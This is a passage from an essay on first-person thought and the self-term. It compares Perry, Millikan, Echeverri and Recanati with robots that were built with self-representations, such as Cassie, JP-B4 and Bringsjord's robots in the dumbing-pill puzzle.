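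Millikan also has an explanation for why people express these thoughts with "I" and not with their own names, even if the thoughts contain an inner name. She argues that people always speak through the body they control, so a speaker who understands English and knows which body that is knows that any "I" she chooses to utter will refer to whoever controls that body. Millikan doubts that even this knowledge is guaranteed, since neurological damage has produced stranger delusions.

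In a later, expanded version of the paper, Millikan suspects that even the name is usually unnecessary. A person who tells herself "And now to bed" doesn't mention who is going, and someone who reads "Close the door, please" on a sign doesn't need it to name her. Millikan compares intentions with the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to nectar. The dance shows the direction of the nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of it stands for the sun, and no change to the dance would make it give directions relative to the moon. Similarly, a person's intentions guide only her own actions, so they don't have to specify who is to act.

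This brings her close to Perry's 1986 position, though her case concerns intentions and his concerned the weather. But bees need no sign for the sun because every dance uses the same sun. If Millikan reads in a letter that Ruth Millikan has missed an appointment, she has to connect a name that could have been anyone's with what she herself does next. She would still need an active name to make that connection.

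### Whom a copy thinks about

Perry and Millikan explain in much the same way why the shopper looks in his cart, but they disagree about what fixes the reference of his self-term. We can show this disagreement by copying an agent, as in the example of the copied process.

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of Millikan, including her memories, and leaves it in the berry patch while the original is at home. The copy sees a bear, forms a belief it would express as "A bear is about to attack me", and runs. Both accounts explain why the copy runs, since it has the original's abilities, connected to its self-term in the same way.

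On Perry's account the belief is about the copy, because the copy is the believer. The belief is therefore true. The copy has also inherited the belief "I was born in Philadelphia", which is true of Millikan but false of the copy.

Millikan doesn't discuss copies, and calling the self-term a name leaves open whether a copy's @RM refers to the original or to the copy. Names usually keep their bearers when they pass from one user to another. If @RM does too, the copy's belief about Philadelphia is still true, because it is about the original. But the copy's belief about the bear is false, since no bear is about to attack the original, who is at home. The copy would then escape by acting on a false belief, and all its later successes in looking after itself would depend on beliefs about someone else. These consequences seem hard to accept just to keep its beliefs about Philadelphia true.

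The other answer is that the term names whoever its owner can directly control by using it. This fits Millikan's description of @RM better, and it makes the copy's term refer to the copy, as on Perry's account. However, the same rule then applies to the original, the copy and everyone else. The rule is that an active name refers to whoever has it, which sounds like the rule for "I".

Millikan could reply that this rule only describes how active names get their bearers. A priest who christens a baby "Ruth" gives the name to whichever baby he is holding, and "Ruth" is still a name. Once Ruth has it, people can use it without knowing about the christening. Copying would then be like another christening, giving the copy a new name that happens to look like the old one.

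### The reply from integration

Santiago Echeverri's *Putting I-Thoughts to Work* (2021), in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defends an indexical rule against Millikan. It opens with a scene from school. An angry teacher shouted "Please leave the room!" and Echeverri looked round at Laura, who had good grades, and Paul, the teacher's nephew. Echeverri concluded "He is talking to me" and decided to leave.

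Echeverri describes the self-concept as a device for integrating information from different channels. A reflexive channel, such as the sense of one's own posture, normally delivers information about its owner, and corresponds to Perry's normally self-informative ways of finding out. A non-reflexive channel, such as a mirror or a shout, may deliver information about anyone. When someone sees a ball flying at him and thinks "That ball is approaching me", he makes explicit a subject that the visual experience had left implicit. Echeverri calls this articulation. When he works out that a shout was meant for him, he anchors it, turning information that could have concerned someone else into a thought about himself. He can then use either thought in practical reasoning or combine it with others, as Kant might have combined "I am a philosopher" with "I am old".

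We then have two candidate rules for the concept that Santiago uses in the classroom:

Reflexive rule: an occurrence of *I* in someone's thinking refers to whoever is doing that thinking.

Name rule: *Santiago* refers to Santiago.

Echeverri chooses between them with two principles about explanation. One is that when a representation does its job, its relation to what it represents explains why. If Hannah finds a restaurant in New York with a map of New York, the match between map and city explains her success. If Pierre finds it with a map of Paris, he is lucky. Echeverri notes that Millikan relies on this principle when she explains how bees find nectar by following a dance.

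The other principle is that an explanation should be neither too general nor too specific. If a bus killed Johnny, "An object hit him" is too general, because a pillow is also an object and wouldn't have killed him. "A bus travelling at the speed of light hit him" is too specific, because a bus at an ordinary speed would have killed him too.

He applies the principles to four versions of the classroom scene:

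| What Santiago thinks | What happens next |
|---|---|
| "He is talking to me" | He intends to leave |
| "He is talking to Santiago", without realising that he is Santiago | He does not form the intention to leave |
| "He is talking to me", while wanting to defy the teacher | He intends to stay |
| "He is talking to me", which brings back memories of bullying | He wonders when the teacher will stop bullying him |

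According to Echeverri, the name rule is too general because it also holds in the second row, where Santiago does nothing. Millikan can exclude that row by adding that the self-name has a direct connection to abilities and dispositions to act. Echeverri objects that her explanation is now too specific, because in the last two rows the same thought doesn't dispose Santiago to leave. He argues that the reflexive rule avoids both faults. It identifies the person the thought is about with the person who thinks it, and leaving, defiantly staying and wondering about the bullying all make sense only if they are the same person.

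The objection from the last two rows is weak. Millikan connects @RM to a person's abilities in general, not to a particular act like leaving the room. She also expects a thinker to use the term in inferences. @RM can therefore combine with a wish to defy the teacher, in which case Santiago stays in his seat.

His appeal to the map principle is stronger, as the copy in the berry patch shows. If @RM still referred to the original, its reference would have no more to do with the copy's escape than Pierre's map has to do with New York. Under the reflexive rule, the belief is true of the copy, and its truth explains why running was a good idea. But Millikan can say this too if she lets the name's role determine its bearer.

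The reflexive rule also needs a special role. Echeverri considers a shopper who thinks "I am making a mess" but keeps searching for the culprit. The rule holds for this shopper, since his thought is about him. Echeverri says the search presupposes that the culprit is someone else, so it doesn't fit the relation the rule describes. This describes well what has gone wrong, but the rule doesn't prevent it. It can be prevented only if the shopper's "I" is connected to what he does, whichever rule "I" follows.

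Echeverri also answers Millikan's point that nobody has to check whose head a thought is in. He replies that an inner term can get its reference from its context without anyone consulting the context. Psychologists accept that people have mental maps, although nobody compares a mental map with landmarks as a walker does with a paper one. A related objection is that a person's *I* never shifts its reference. Echeverri replies that all thinkers share the concept, and its reference shifts from thinker to thinker. On Millikan's view, each person could have a different term, which would make it harder to state a psychological generalization about everyone who thinks "I am making a mess". Millikan could still generalize over active names by their role, much as we generalize over hearts in different species.

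Part of the disagreement is about the word "indexical". Echeverri applies it to any representation whose reference depends on a relation between an occurrence of it and the circumstances of that occurrence. Millikan applies it only where an interpreter has to use the circumstances to work out the reference. She allows, for example, that when Perry's professor thinks that the meeting is now, the time of his thought represents the time of the meeting. She compares this to a drawing on which one centimetre represents one centimetre, and denies that the thought's time is indexical. It is indexical by Echeverri's definition, so here they disagree only about the word and agree on how the thought gets its reference.

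Palmira argues in *Questions of Reference and the Reflexivity of First-Person Thought* that the rule for "I" can explain the special security of first-person reference only if we interpret it in epistemic terms, as concerning what the thinker knows. Lucy O'Brien and Christopher Peacocke, whom Echeverri cites, hold that thinkers combine two sources of information when they think "I", a tacit grasp of the rule and an awareness of their own mental activity.

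Even Echeverri allows that a person's lasting picture of himself, which includes his birthday and his convictions, may work like a name. A child may also use her own name where others use "I", as in Perry's example of a girl called Eloise. Perry came to think that first-person thought requires the function of "I" but not the word itself. Echeverri replies that the child's choice of word doesn't show how the concept behind it gets its reference.

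Echeverri doesn't claim to show that acting requires an indexical concept. He admits that other concepts might serve even for integrating information, such as one that follows the reflexive rule but works only while its owner raises his left hand. He also holds that the shopper's discovery needn't lead to action. Once the shopper has anchored the information about the mess, he may straighten the sack, but he may also just think "Oh, I'm so clumsy!" or remember the episode for later, as Perry evidently did.

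## Robots and reasoners with a built-in self term, 1997 to 2015

Perry and Millikan explained a person's self-term by the information that goes into it and the actions that come out. Anyone who builds a robot with a self-term has to supply both connections. The Buffalo group did this for Cassie, a SNePS program that until then could talk about herself but not move, in a NASA-sponsored project from 1994 to 1997. *Embodied Cassie* (Shapiro 1998) describes her new body, a wheeled Nomad robot with a pair of cameras. She shared a room 17 feet square with a yellow cube and a blue cube that stood for two people, Stu and Bill, and with coloured balls that stood for a green robot and three identical red ones. Stu or Bill could tell her in simple English to find, follow or go to any of the others.

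### From a command to the wheels

Cassie's architecture, GLAIR (Grounded Layered Architecture with Integrated Reasoning), has three layers. The knowledge layer stores her beliefs as SNePS terms and does the reasoning. The bottom layer controls the cameras and wheels. The perceptuo-motor layer between them has a routine for each basic action and pairs Cassie's terms with codes the vision system can use. For example, it pairs her term for green with colour 11 and her term for robots with shape 22.

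Suppose Stu says "Go to the green robot" while Cassie is looking at him.

1. The language program finds Cassie's term for the green robot, B6, and passes the act `goto(B6)` to the executive, the program that carries out acts.
2. The executive finds a rule in the knowledge layer that an agent must be looking at a thing in order to go to it, and another that the way to be looking at a thing is to find it. It therefore starts with `find(B6)`.
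3. The routine for finding looks up colour 11 and shape 22. The vision system moves the cameras until they focus on something that fits.
4. The routine adds the belief `Occurs(Act(B1, find(B6)), B13)`, where B1 is Cassie's term for herself and B13 is a term for the time. Cassie says "I found the green robot." The routine also puts a symbol for what she is looking at into a short-term visual memory.
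5. The executive now calls the routine for going, which drives the wheels towards whatever is in the visual memory.
6. This routine adds the belief that B1 went to B6, and Cassie says "I went to the green robot."

The rules in step 2 apply to any agent, so Cassie could also use them to work out that Bill must look at the green robot before he goes to it. But the executive acts only on the instances that concern Cassie. It uses whichever term it finds in a variable called `*I`, so B1 is not hard-coded. When Cassie could only talk, she could use her rule about falling trees to predict what Mary or she herself would do, but neither prediction produced any movement. With the executive, a belief about B1 can change what her body does, while the same belief about Bill does not.

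The act `goto(B6)` contains an action and a thing to go to, but not the agent, B1. Cassie needs the longer `Act(B1, goto(B6))` to remember or report what she did, but the executive controls only one body, so a command to it doesn't have to specify who should act. Millikan thought human intentions work the same way.

A later version of GLAIR also has policies, which lead from beliefs to acts. *The GLAIR Cognitive Architecture* (Shapiro and Bona, 2010) gives the example "when the walk light comes on, cross the street". Cassie can adopt a policy, but she can't believe or perform it. An agent that believes it should cross may still not do so, but if it has adopted the policy, it will at least try to cross when it comes to believe that the light is on. If we gave Cassie the policy of moving away whenever a tree is about to fall on B1, she would move as soon as a user told her about the tree. She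 would not need the further belief that she believed it, which the rule for predicting Mary's behaviour required.

### What is special about B1

The talking Cassie already had pointers for "I" and "now". In GLAIR, these pointers are registers in the perceptuo-motor layer, which are variables that other parts of the program consult. There is also a third register for "you".

| Register | Whom or what its term stands for | When it changes | How the language program uses it |
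|---|---|---|---|
| I | Cassie | It stays the same | For "you" when a user speaks, and "I" when Cassie does |
| YOU | The person she is talking to | When she starts talking to someone else | For "I" when a user speaks, and "you" when Cassie does |
| NOW | The present time | When she acts | To choose the tense of her sentences |

If Bill says "Come here", Cassie interprets "here" as the place where YOU is, goes to Bill, and says "I came to you." If she later tells Stu about it, she refers to Bill by name. Her term for Bill is the same in both conversations, but her wording changes because the YOU register holds Bill in the first and Stu in the second.

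B1 is an ordinary term except that a register points to it. *Anchoring in a grounded layered architecture with integrated reasoning* (Shapiro and Ismail, 2003) takes its examples from a simulation in which B1 is paired with the description "cyan circle", just as the term for Stu is paired with "yellow square". Cassie could therefore recognize herself in a mirror, which Perry's shopper failed to do. But she would do it the way she recognizes Stu, by matching a description, so she might mistake a second cyan robot for herself.

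Cassie doesn't use this description to find out what she is doing. Shapiro knows whether he is sitting down without having to reason about it, though an observer might have to. He calls this first-person privileged knowledge, and he gave Cassie a version of it by having each action routine add the belief that she is performing that action. He argued that this belief counts as knowledge because the act itself produces it, which makes it justified and true.

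This argument failed on the real robot. The routine for going somewhere started the movement but ended before the robot arrived, so Cassie would say "I went to Bill" while her body was probably still crossing the floor. When someone told her to go to the green robot and then to Bill, the routines finished so quickly that she seemed to skip the green robot. Cassie correctly identified which robot was moving but misreported what it had done. Shapiro concluded that the knowledge layer needed feedback from the body. Twelve years later, Shapiro and Bona were still planning to build such feedback into the architecture, although some of their agents already listened to their own speech to tell when they had finished a sentence.

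GLAIR also has a register for each kind of activity, such as speech or vision, which records what Cassie is currently doing. Cassie reads from a register that she is looking at a robot, whereas many AI systems would infer this from having started looking and done nothing since to stop. When a user asks her to find a robot and she is already looking at one called Robbie, she says "I am looking at Robbie" and does not move her cameras.

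### A present that moves during reasoning

The I register never changes, but NOW changes every time Cassie acts. Ismail and Shapiro (2000), in *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time*, showed that this causes trouble even with simple instructions. Suppose Cassie works in a factory and should leave the building when the fire alarm sounds. Her beliefs about passing states include times, so her designer might write the rule like this:

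For every time *t*: when the alarm sounds at *t*, leave the building.

If a user then tells Cassie that the alarm sounded yesterday, the rule applies and she leaves. Putting NOW into the rule doesn't help, because NOW is a variable outside Cassie's language. Writing NOW in a rule in effect writes the term it holds at that moment, so the rule would be about the time when Cassie adopted it.

Ismail and Shapiro's solution was to leave time out of the rule, which becomes "When the alarm sounds, leave the building". The inference program supplies the time. When Cassie comes to believe that the alarm sounds at *t*, the program checks whether *t* is the term in NOW and applies the rule only if it is. The present is an unarticulated constituent of the rule, as Z-land is of the Z-landers' beliefs about rain.

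The second problem arises when Cassie has to act to answer a question about the present. She wants to cross a street if the walk light is on. At time *t*₁ she asks herself whether it is on at *t*₁, and turns her cameras to look. Turning is an act, so NOW moves to *t*₂. She sees that the light is on at *t*₂, but her question was about *t*₁, so she does not cross.

English speakers get by with presents of different sizes. The "now" in "I am now working on my PhD" covers years, and the one in "I am now sitting in my office" perhaps an hour. Ismail and Shapiro therefore proposed that NOW should hold a stack of times, each of them part of the one below:

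1. Cassie asks whether the light is on at *t*₁, which is at the top of the stack.
2. Before she looks, she puts a shorter time, *t*₂, on top of *t*₁.
3. When she turns her cameras, *t*₃ replaces *t*₂. The longer present *t*₁ stays underneath.
4. She sees that the light is on and records that it is on during some period *t*₄ that includes *t*₃.
5. She removes *t*₃, which brings *t*₁ back to the top, and assumes that *t*₄ includes *t*₁ as well.
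6. It follows that the light is on at *t*₁, and she crosses.

The reasoning depends on the assumption in step 5, which is reasonable if walk lights stay on for much longer than it takes to turn a camera. But Cassie's observations don't guarantee it. Ismail and Shapiro recognized this as a variant of the frame problem, the old problem of working out what stays the same while other things change. They offered the stack only as a sketch, and had not decided when Cassie should add a time to it or remove one.

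### Ismail's indexical thinking without indexical thoughts

In 2012 Ismail generalized the solution to the fire-alarm problem into an account of indexicals in action. He reduced the other indexicals that matter for action to "I" and "now". For example, "here" becomes "the location of I now", and "you" becomes "the person I am addressing now". Since he held that the inner "I" is a constant, he only had to explain "now".

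He required an account of "now" to cover two uses of the word. Someone who says "It is now raining" uses it to mark the present tense. Someone who pins the note "I am not in now" to a door means by "now" whatever time a visitor reads the note. An agent needs the first use to tell present facts from past ones, and the second for standing instructions like the one about the fire alarm. The account also had to let time pass without much computation or special assumptions about time or the agent.

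One rival was active logic. *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* applies it to planners who must finish thinking before a deadline. The reasoner works in steps of fixed length and compares the time that has passed with the time left. At each step it replaces its belief that the time is, say, 7 with the belief that it is 8. Ismail objected to using whole numbers for times because, if one event happened at step 7 and another at step 8, a user can't later tell the system that a third came between them.

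In his own proposal the language of belief contains no indexicals. An agent's state has three parts: its beliefs, its directives (which resemble GLAIR's policies), and the state of its perceptuo-motor layer, including NOW. Two rules connect them:

- If the agent has the directive Whenever(*s*, *α*), believes that *s* holds at the time in NOW, and has no other act waiting, it schedules the act *α*.
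- When it performs a basic act *α*, it starts the motor routine for *α*, adds the belief that I did *α* at a new time *t*₂, and moves NOW to a later time *t*₃.

The agent never has to erase a belief just because time has passed. "The light is on at *t*₁" remains true but stops guiding action once NOW moves to a later time. Ismail applies the rules to Perry's shopper, who has the directive Whenever(Messy(I), FixIt). In the table, *c* is a term for the person who wrote "The Problem of the Essential Indexical".

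| Clock | Time in NOW | What the shopper comes to believe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *t*₁ | Nothing about a mess | He carries on |
| 12:01 | *t*₂ | *c* is making a mess at *t*₂ | He carries on |
| 12:02 | *t*₃ | I = *c*, and *c* is still making a mess, so I am making a mess at *t*₃ | He fixes it |

The shopper acts at 12:02 because he has a belief about I and because *t*₃ matches NOW. He doesn't need to know the clock time.

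Ismail describes his proposal as trading indexical thoughts for indexical thought, and it keeps more of Perry's view than it might seem to. Perry distinguished what someone believes from the state of believing it, and used the state to explain the action. Ismail's agent can believe at both 12:02 and 12:10 that it is making a mess at *t*₃, but this belief makes it act only at 12:02, because the agent's state changes when the NOW register moves. The proposal therefore shows that no sentence in the agent's memory has to be indexical, but not that the agent could do without something that picks out the present, since the NOW register does this.

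### The robot that couldn't find I

Donald Perlis, one of the founders of active logic, argued in 1997 that consciousness helps an agent notice its errors, recognize them as its own and correct them, and that this requires a concept of self with a very strong kind of self-reference. Cassie had a self-concept on her way to Bill, but she could not notice the error because she had no feedback from her wheels.

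Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, asked what makes a symbol in a robot's memory stand for that robot in the way a self-concept requires. Their example is JP-B4, a robot that is leaking oil. Under its rules, a robot that leaks oil needs repair, and a robot that needs repair should go to the repair shop. To get robot *x* there, its program finds *x*, grabs it and tows it. If JP-B4 stores the sentence `leaking_oil(I)`, the program will look for a robot called I, and will probably report that it can't find one.

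If the programmer adds a line that sends the robot to the shop when *x* is "JP-B4", the sentence `leaking_oil(JP-B4)` has that effect without any "I". The programmer can also have the language program say "I" wherever the memory contains "JP-B4", so that the robot explains itself in normal English. Anderson and Perlis conclude that a symbol "I" is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-representation. The self-representing symbol is the one with the right connection to the parts of the system that produce action, whatever that symbol looks like. They credit Millikan with this idea, which the robot implements with one added line of code.

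They then ask how information reaches that symbol. Perry's shopper can infer that he is making a mess from the belief that he is the only bearded philosopher in the store. If he inferred that belief from another description, he needed a further belief that he fitted that description, and so on. To end the regress, he must have had a way of thinking about himself that didn't depend on recognizing himself as the person who fits a description.

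A robot can be built so that it never has to work out whether a location reading is its own. If JP-B4 carries a satellite receiver, the receiver can write its readings straight into memory as `at_location(JP-B4, x, y)`. If the readings came from a camera that locates every robot in the room, JP-B4 would still have to work out which robot it was. Anderson and Perlis therefore regard the basic grasp of oneself as a stipulation that the system's structure makes coherent. In people, they assign this role to the body's sense of itself. A stipulation can't misidentify its subject, but the rest of the belief can still be false, as with Cassie's "I went to Bill".

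Ismail claims that the inner "I" is a constant because each agent's language is private. Another of Anderson and Perlis's examples is a problem for this claim. They imagine rescue robots that can read each other's memories. JP-B4 believes that a train is rushing towards it, and KQ-C5 believes that it must keep still to avoid a tiger. If the robots pool these beliefs without recording whose they are, JP-B4 may keep still in front of the train, and KQ-C5 may run from the train and be caught by the tiger. Anderson and Perlis would label each belief with its owner's name. If both robots used the constant I, the pooled memory would contain one symbol for two robots, and a reader would have to know which robot each sentence came from to interpret it, as with indexicals in conversation. Ismail's claim holds for a robot that does not share its thoughts, or for a team whose members use different constants.

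### Whether the inner "I" has to refer

Anderson and Perlis held that JP-B4's symbol represents JP-B4. John Pollock, a philosopher who spent years building a reasoning program called OSCAR, and Jenann Ismael defended a view they called nolipsism in "So You Think You Exist?" (2006). According to nolipsism, an agent can reason with "I" even if the term doesn't refer to anything. Pollock and Ismael agreed that a sophisticated, general-purpose agent needs a term for itself that isn't short for a description, and that anyone who built a robot with human-like abilities would have to include one. But they held that the agent's reasoning would be equally correct whether or not the term referred. They also argued, from the way "I" functions in reasoning, that it can't refer to the agent's body or any part of it, so it must refer either to something non-physical or to nothing. They preferred to say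 that it doesn't refer.

No step of JP-B4's program checks what "JP-B4" refers to. The receiver writes the symbol, the repair routine reads it, and the robot drives to the shop. Cassie's program likewise sends the vision system a code for blue and a code for cubes without checking that her term for Bill refers to him. If the lack of a check made reference irrelevant, it would be irrelevant for every term in every program. Reference matters when we explain why a program succeeds. Driving to the shop is a good response to `leaking_oil(JP-B4)` because the robot that drives there is the one with the leak. The simplest way to put this is that the symbol refers to that robot and the sentence is true.

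The conclusion therefore depends on the argument that "I" can't refer to the body, and Frege's puzzle is a problem for that argument. An agent may treat "I" and "this body" differently in its reasoning even if both refer to the same thing, just as a stargazer may treat "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differently.

Ismael later wrote a book on these questions, *The Situated Self*. Teller's *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical* illustrates some of its ideas with toy robots that lack even an inner "I". Each robot has its own colour and moves about a grid surrounded by mirrors, in which it can see itself and the others. A message board displays instructions such as "Red robot: move to B5". In one version, each robot has a register naming its colour and obeys an instruction only if the colours match. In the other version, a robot has no such register, so it reads the message, stamps its feet,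 looks in the mirrors to see which robot is stamping, and obeys if that robot is red. This method works because only one robot moves at a time and each robot's decision module is wired to its own feet.

Teller uses the example against the claim that action requires indexicals. The example counts less against Pollock and Ismael, whose claim concerned agents with much broader abilities. The stamping robot keeps no record of which robot it is, so it has to stamp again for each message. If it learned on Monday that the red robot's battery was weak, it could not store this as a fact about itself for use on Tuesday.

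### The silenced robots

In "Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness" (2015), Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues describe giving three small humanoid robots a puzzle that also depends on a robot observing its own action. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed the puzzle ten years earlier, in a series of games meant to separate conscious people from robots and zombies. The experimenter tells the robots that two of them have received a "dumbing pill", which makes them unable to speak, and that the third has received a placebo. (In fact a tap on the head switches off a robot's speech.) The experimenter then asks which pill they received. Two robots stay silent. The third stands up and says that it doesn't know, hears itself say so, and then corrects itself, saying it now knows that it didn't get the dumbing pill.

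In simplified form, with *r* for the third robot and *K* for what *r* knows, the reasoning is:

1. *K*(anyone who received the dumbing pill cannot speak)
2. *K*(*r*\* has just spoken)
3. Therefore *K*(*r*\* did not receive the dumbing pill)

The first premise comes from the rules of the game and the second from what the robot hears. Before the robot speaks, it has only the first premise, which is compatible with either pill, so "I don't know" is the right answer at that point.

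The star is the first-person operator in the logic Bringsjord's group used. It turns a term for an agent into a term for that agent as it thinks of itself, and descends from Castañeda's "he*". Without the star, the second line would mean only that *r* knows that *r* has spoken. A robot could know this without realizing that it was *r*, as ROB could know that ROB was at a certain square. It could then conclude that *r* had received the placebo and still be unable to say which pill *it* had received.

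The operator expresses the second premise, but the logic doesn't explain how a sound in a microphone becomes a belief about *r*\*. Before the proof begins, some other part of the robot has to identify the voice as the robot's own. It might recognize the voice, or notice that the sound arrived just as the robot sent a sentence to its loudspeaker. Most of what is first-personal about the performance happens in this earlier step.

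A pass shows that one robot can connect speech, hearing, a self-term and a proof well enough to revise its answer. Cassie, in her 1998 body, might not have passed. If her routine for speaking had worked like her routine for going, it would have added the belief "I spoke" as soon as it sent the command. She would then have concluded that she had received the placebo even with her loudspeaker switched off. A robot has to distinguish trying to speak from speaking to get the right answer in both cases.

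But a much simpler device could pass too. Like Teller's robot when it stamps its feet, it could send a sound to its loudspeaker and check whether its microphone picked anything up at that moment. If so, it would play the recorded sentence "I did not get the dumbing pill." This device has no beliefs about itself and can do nothing else with the result. The experimenters knew the puzzle in advance and gave their robots the premises it required, so their success gives little reason to expect them to solve a different puzzle about the self. It also does not show that the robots were conscious, and Bringsjord's group did not claim that it did. They aimed to build machines that pass such tests, and Bringsjord has long argued that no machine can have conscious experience.

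## The SELF file, from 2007

The robot in the pill puzzle could work out its answer only after some part of it had treated the voice it heard as the robot's own. People have to sort what they learn in the same way, and the philosopher François Recanati has a detailed theory of how they do it. He treated Perry's self-notion as one case of a general theory of mental files. Starting with his book *Perspectival Thought* (2007), he combined this theory with an account of thoughts that concern the thinker even though nothing in them stands for her.

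### How a file gets its object

Suppose Anna Berg is at a party, watching a man dance, and believes he is drunk and wearing a blue shirt. Recanati (2009), in *De re and de se*, would say that she has opened a mental file on him, an item in her mind that stores her beliefs about him. Even if the shirt is green and the man has drunk only water, the file is still about him, because her watching him, rather than the file's contents, determines whom it is about. By contrast, when Anna thinks that the strongest man in the world can lift 150 kilos, her thought is about whoever is strongest, and she needn't stand in any such relation to him.

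The relations that matter are those through which a thinker can gain information about a thing. Recanati calls them epistemically rewarding. For example, holding an object reveals its weight, and hearing of Cicero through a chain of speakers allows people today to think about him. In a 2014 interview with APhEx, Recanati said that thought can represent things because it is in the same world as they are, not because of some mysterious fit between the two.

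Anna's file contains nothing that stands for the relation of watching. Recanati disagrees here with Lewis, who holds that in thinking about the dancer, Anna ascribes to herself the property of watching someone who is dancing. This seems to require Anna to have a concept of the relation. Recanati objects that a child can see that a man is dancing without such a concept, and that people can think about Cicero without the concept of a causal chain of speakers.

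Files come in types, and each type has its own relation:

| File | Relation that fixes its reference | How long the relation lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "That man" | Watching him | Until Anna loses sight of him |
| HERE | Being in the place | Until she leaves |
| "Cicero" | Any information-yielding relation to him, such as reading about him | Indefinitely |
| SELF | Being identical with the person | As long as she exists |

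Recanati (2012), in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, gives two conditions for a file to rest on a relation: the relation determines what the file refers to, and the file exists only as long as the relation does. When Anna loses sight of the dancer, she has to move her information elsewhere or convert the file. The review of *Mental Files* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a typical sequence, in which a file on something the thinker perceives becomes a file on something she remembers and then, if she meets it again, a file on something she recognizes.

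The relation for the SELF file is identity because, as Perry said, Anna can learn about herself in ways that nobody else can, such as by feeling hungry. Recanati (2014), in *First person thought*, points out that identity also guarantees that the file refers to whoever is thinking with it, since Anna can be identical only with herself. A file based on watching might instead refer to a stranger whom Anna saw in a mirror and took for herself.

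A lecture at the Collège de France raises a circularity objection: a thinker must already know that information is about herself before she can put it into this file, so the file can't explain her concept of herself. But hunger can go into the file without any judgement about whose hunger it is, just as the satellite receiver wrote its readings under "JP-B4" without anyone working out which robot they concerned. The thinker only needs to sort information that could have been about someone else, and by then she already has a file to sort it into.

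### Information from outside

Recanati (2014), in *Mental files and identity*, distinguishes proto-files from conceptual files. A proto-file accepts only information that arrives through its own relation, so a proto-SELF file could record hunger and posture but not a date of birth. A conceptual file also accepts information about the same thing that arrives in other ways. Anna's conceptual SELF file can therefore include her birthplace, which she heard from her parents or read on a certificate, as anyone else could have done.

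Such information usually reaches the SELF file through a link to another file. Suppose Anna reads in the newspaper that an Anna Berg has won a prize for a book on lichens. She assumes this is a namesake and opens a new file:

SELF: is hungry, is called Anna Berg, once wrote a book on lichens

Anna Berg in the newspaper: is called Anna Berg, has won a prize

She then notices that the newspaper gives the title of her own book, and accepts the identity "I am that Anna Berg". In Recanati's (2013) terms (*Empty Singular Terms in the Mental-File Framework*), this links the two files and lets information flow between them. Anna can now conclude "I have won a prize", and also that the prizewinner is hungry. She may later merge the files by moving all the consistent information into a new, inclusive file and deleting the two originals. If she keeps the originals, she can use them to describe her earlier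 state of mind, as when she tells a friend that she envied the winner until she found out who it was.

Kaplan's man with the burning trousers has a file on the man he sees reflected in the glass, which records that the man's trousers are on fire, and a SELF file, which doesn't. Both files refer to him, so "His trousers are on fire" and "My trousers are on fire" are true in exactly the same circumstances. But he hasn't linked the two files, so he can accept the first sentence and reject the second without being irrational.

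A thinker can also link files that should be separate. Recanati uses an example from Wittgenstein in which a man feels a pain in his arm after an accident, sees his neighbour's broken arm beside him and mistakes it for his own. His file on the arm he sees is accurate, since that arm is broken, but the false identity "That arm is my arm" puts a false belief into his SELF file.

Files can also represent other people's thoughts. An indexed file is a file with an index to another person, and it stands for the file that person uses. Anna could use a SELF file indexed to John to represent his belief that he\* is rich. This file resembles B3, the node that Cassie used in 1984 for John as he thinks of himself. Cassie had mistaken B3 for her own self-concept. The index is meant to prevent this mistake, because Anna's information doesn't flow freely into an indexed file even when it is linked to one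 of her own.

### Immunity to error through misidentification

The man with the broken arm beside him was right that an arm was broken but wrong about whose it was. Wright (2012) describes the basic case of such an error: a thinker is right that one thing has a certain property, but confuses it with another thing and so credits the wrong one with the property. The reasoning has this form:

1. *b* is F.
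2. *a* = *b*.
3. Therefore *a* is F.

If you see a stranger running, take him for Tom and conclude that Tom is in a hurry, your mistake is in the identity "that man is Tom". Recanati defines a judgement as immune to error through misidentification if its immediate grounds include no such identity.

Anna may judge that her legs are crossed because she sees a woman with crossed legs in a mirror and takes the woman for herself. She can then sensibly wonder, "Someone's legs are crossed, but are they mine?" If she makes the same judgement because she feels the position of her legs, the question makes no sense. She could still be wrong, for example if her legs have gone numb, but she would not have mistaken someone else's legs for hers. Immunity therefore depends on the grounds for a judgement, and the same sentence can be immune on one occasion but not another. A single judgement can also be immune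 in only one part. When Anna looks in the mirror and thinks "I see that my legs are crossed", she may be wrong about whose legs they are, but not about who is seeing them.

Recanati explains this by separating the content of an experience from its mode, which is the kind of experience it is, such as seeing, remembering or feeling one's limbs. When Anna feels her legs, the content is only that the legs are crossed, and no part of it stands for Anna. The mode determines whose legs they are, since people can feel only their own legs in this way. A thinker doesn't need to represent something that never varies, which is also why the Z-landers' thoughts about rain left out Z-land. Because Anna doesn't have to identify whose legs she feels, she can't misidentify their owner.

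In 2007 Recanati had concluded that only thoughts without a representation of the thinker were immune. He later withdrew this. If someone asks how many people in the room have crossed legs, Anna can answer "Peter, Jim and me". She has seen the two men's legs and felt her own, and she refers to herself as explicitly as she refers to them, but her judgement about herself is still immune. Recanati's revised account allows for this with a step that he calls Reflection:

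| Thought | How the thinker reaches it | Immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | From the feeling of standing | Yes |
| I am standing | By Reflection | Yes |
| I am François Recanati | From other evidence | No |
| François Recanati is standing | From the two thoughts above it | No |

Reflection makes explicit what the mode already settled. It requires a self-concept but no further evidence, so it adds no new way to go wrong. Using the name "Recanati" does add one, because the thinker might not be Recanati. According to *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jenann Ismael similarly argues that immunity is a formal result of moving from representations without an ego to representations that include one. If so, immunity requires no mysterious access to a self, and a machine could have it too.

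Manuel García-Carpintero (2013), in *The Self File and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, argues that thoughts without a subject don't explain immunity any better and fit badly with the SELF file. The 2007 view does contain a tension, because if the most secure first-person thoughts don't use the SELF file, the file seems to have little to do with what is special about them. The revised account reduces this tension by saying that the experience leaves the subject out and the SELF file stores the resulting judgement.

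The mode's guarantee also depends on the wiring. When Ada's nerves carried signals from Ben's legs, she thought "My legs are crossed" because Ben had crossed his. She made a false judgement about herself through a channel that normally carries information only about her. By Recanati's definition she did not misidentify anyone, because she did not reason from a false identity claim.

### Ball's two clocks

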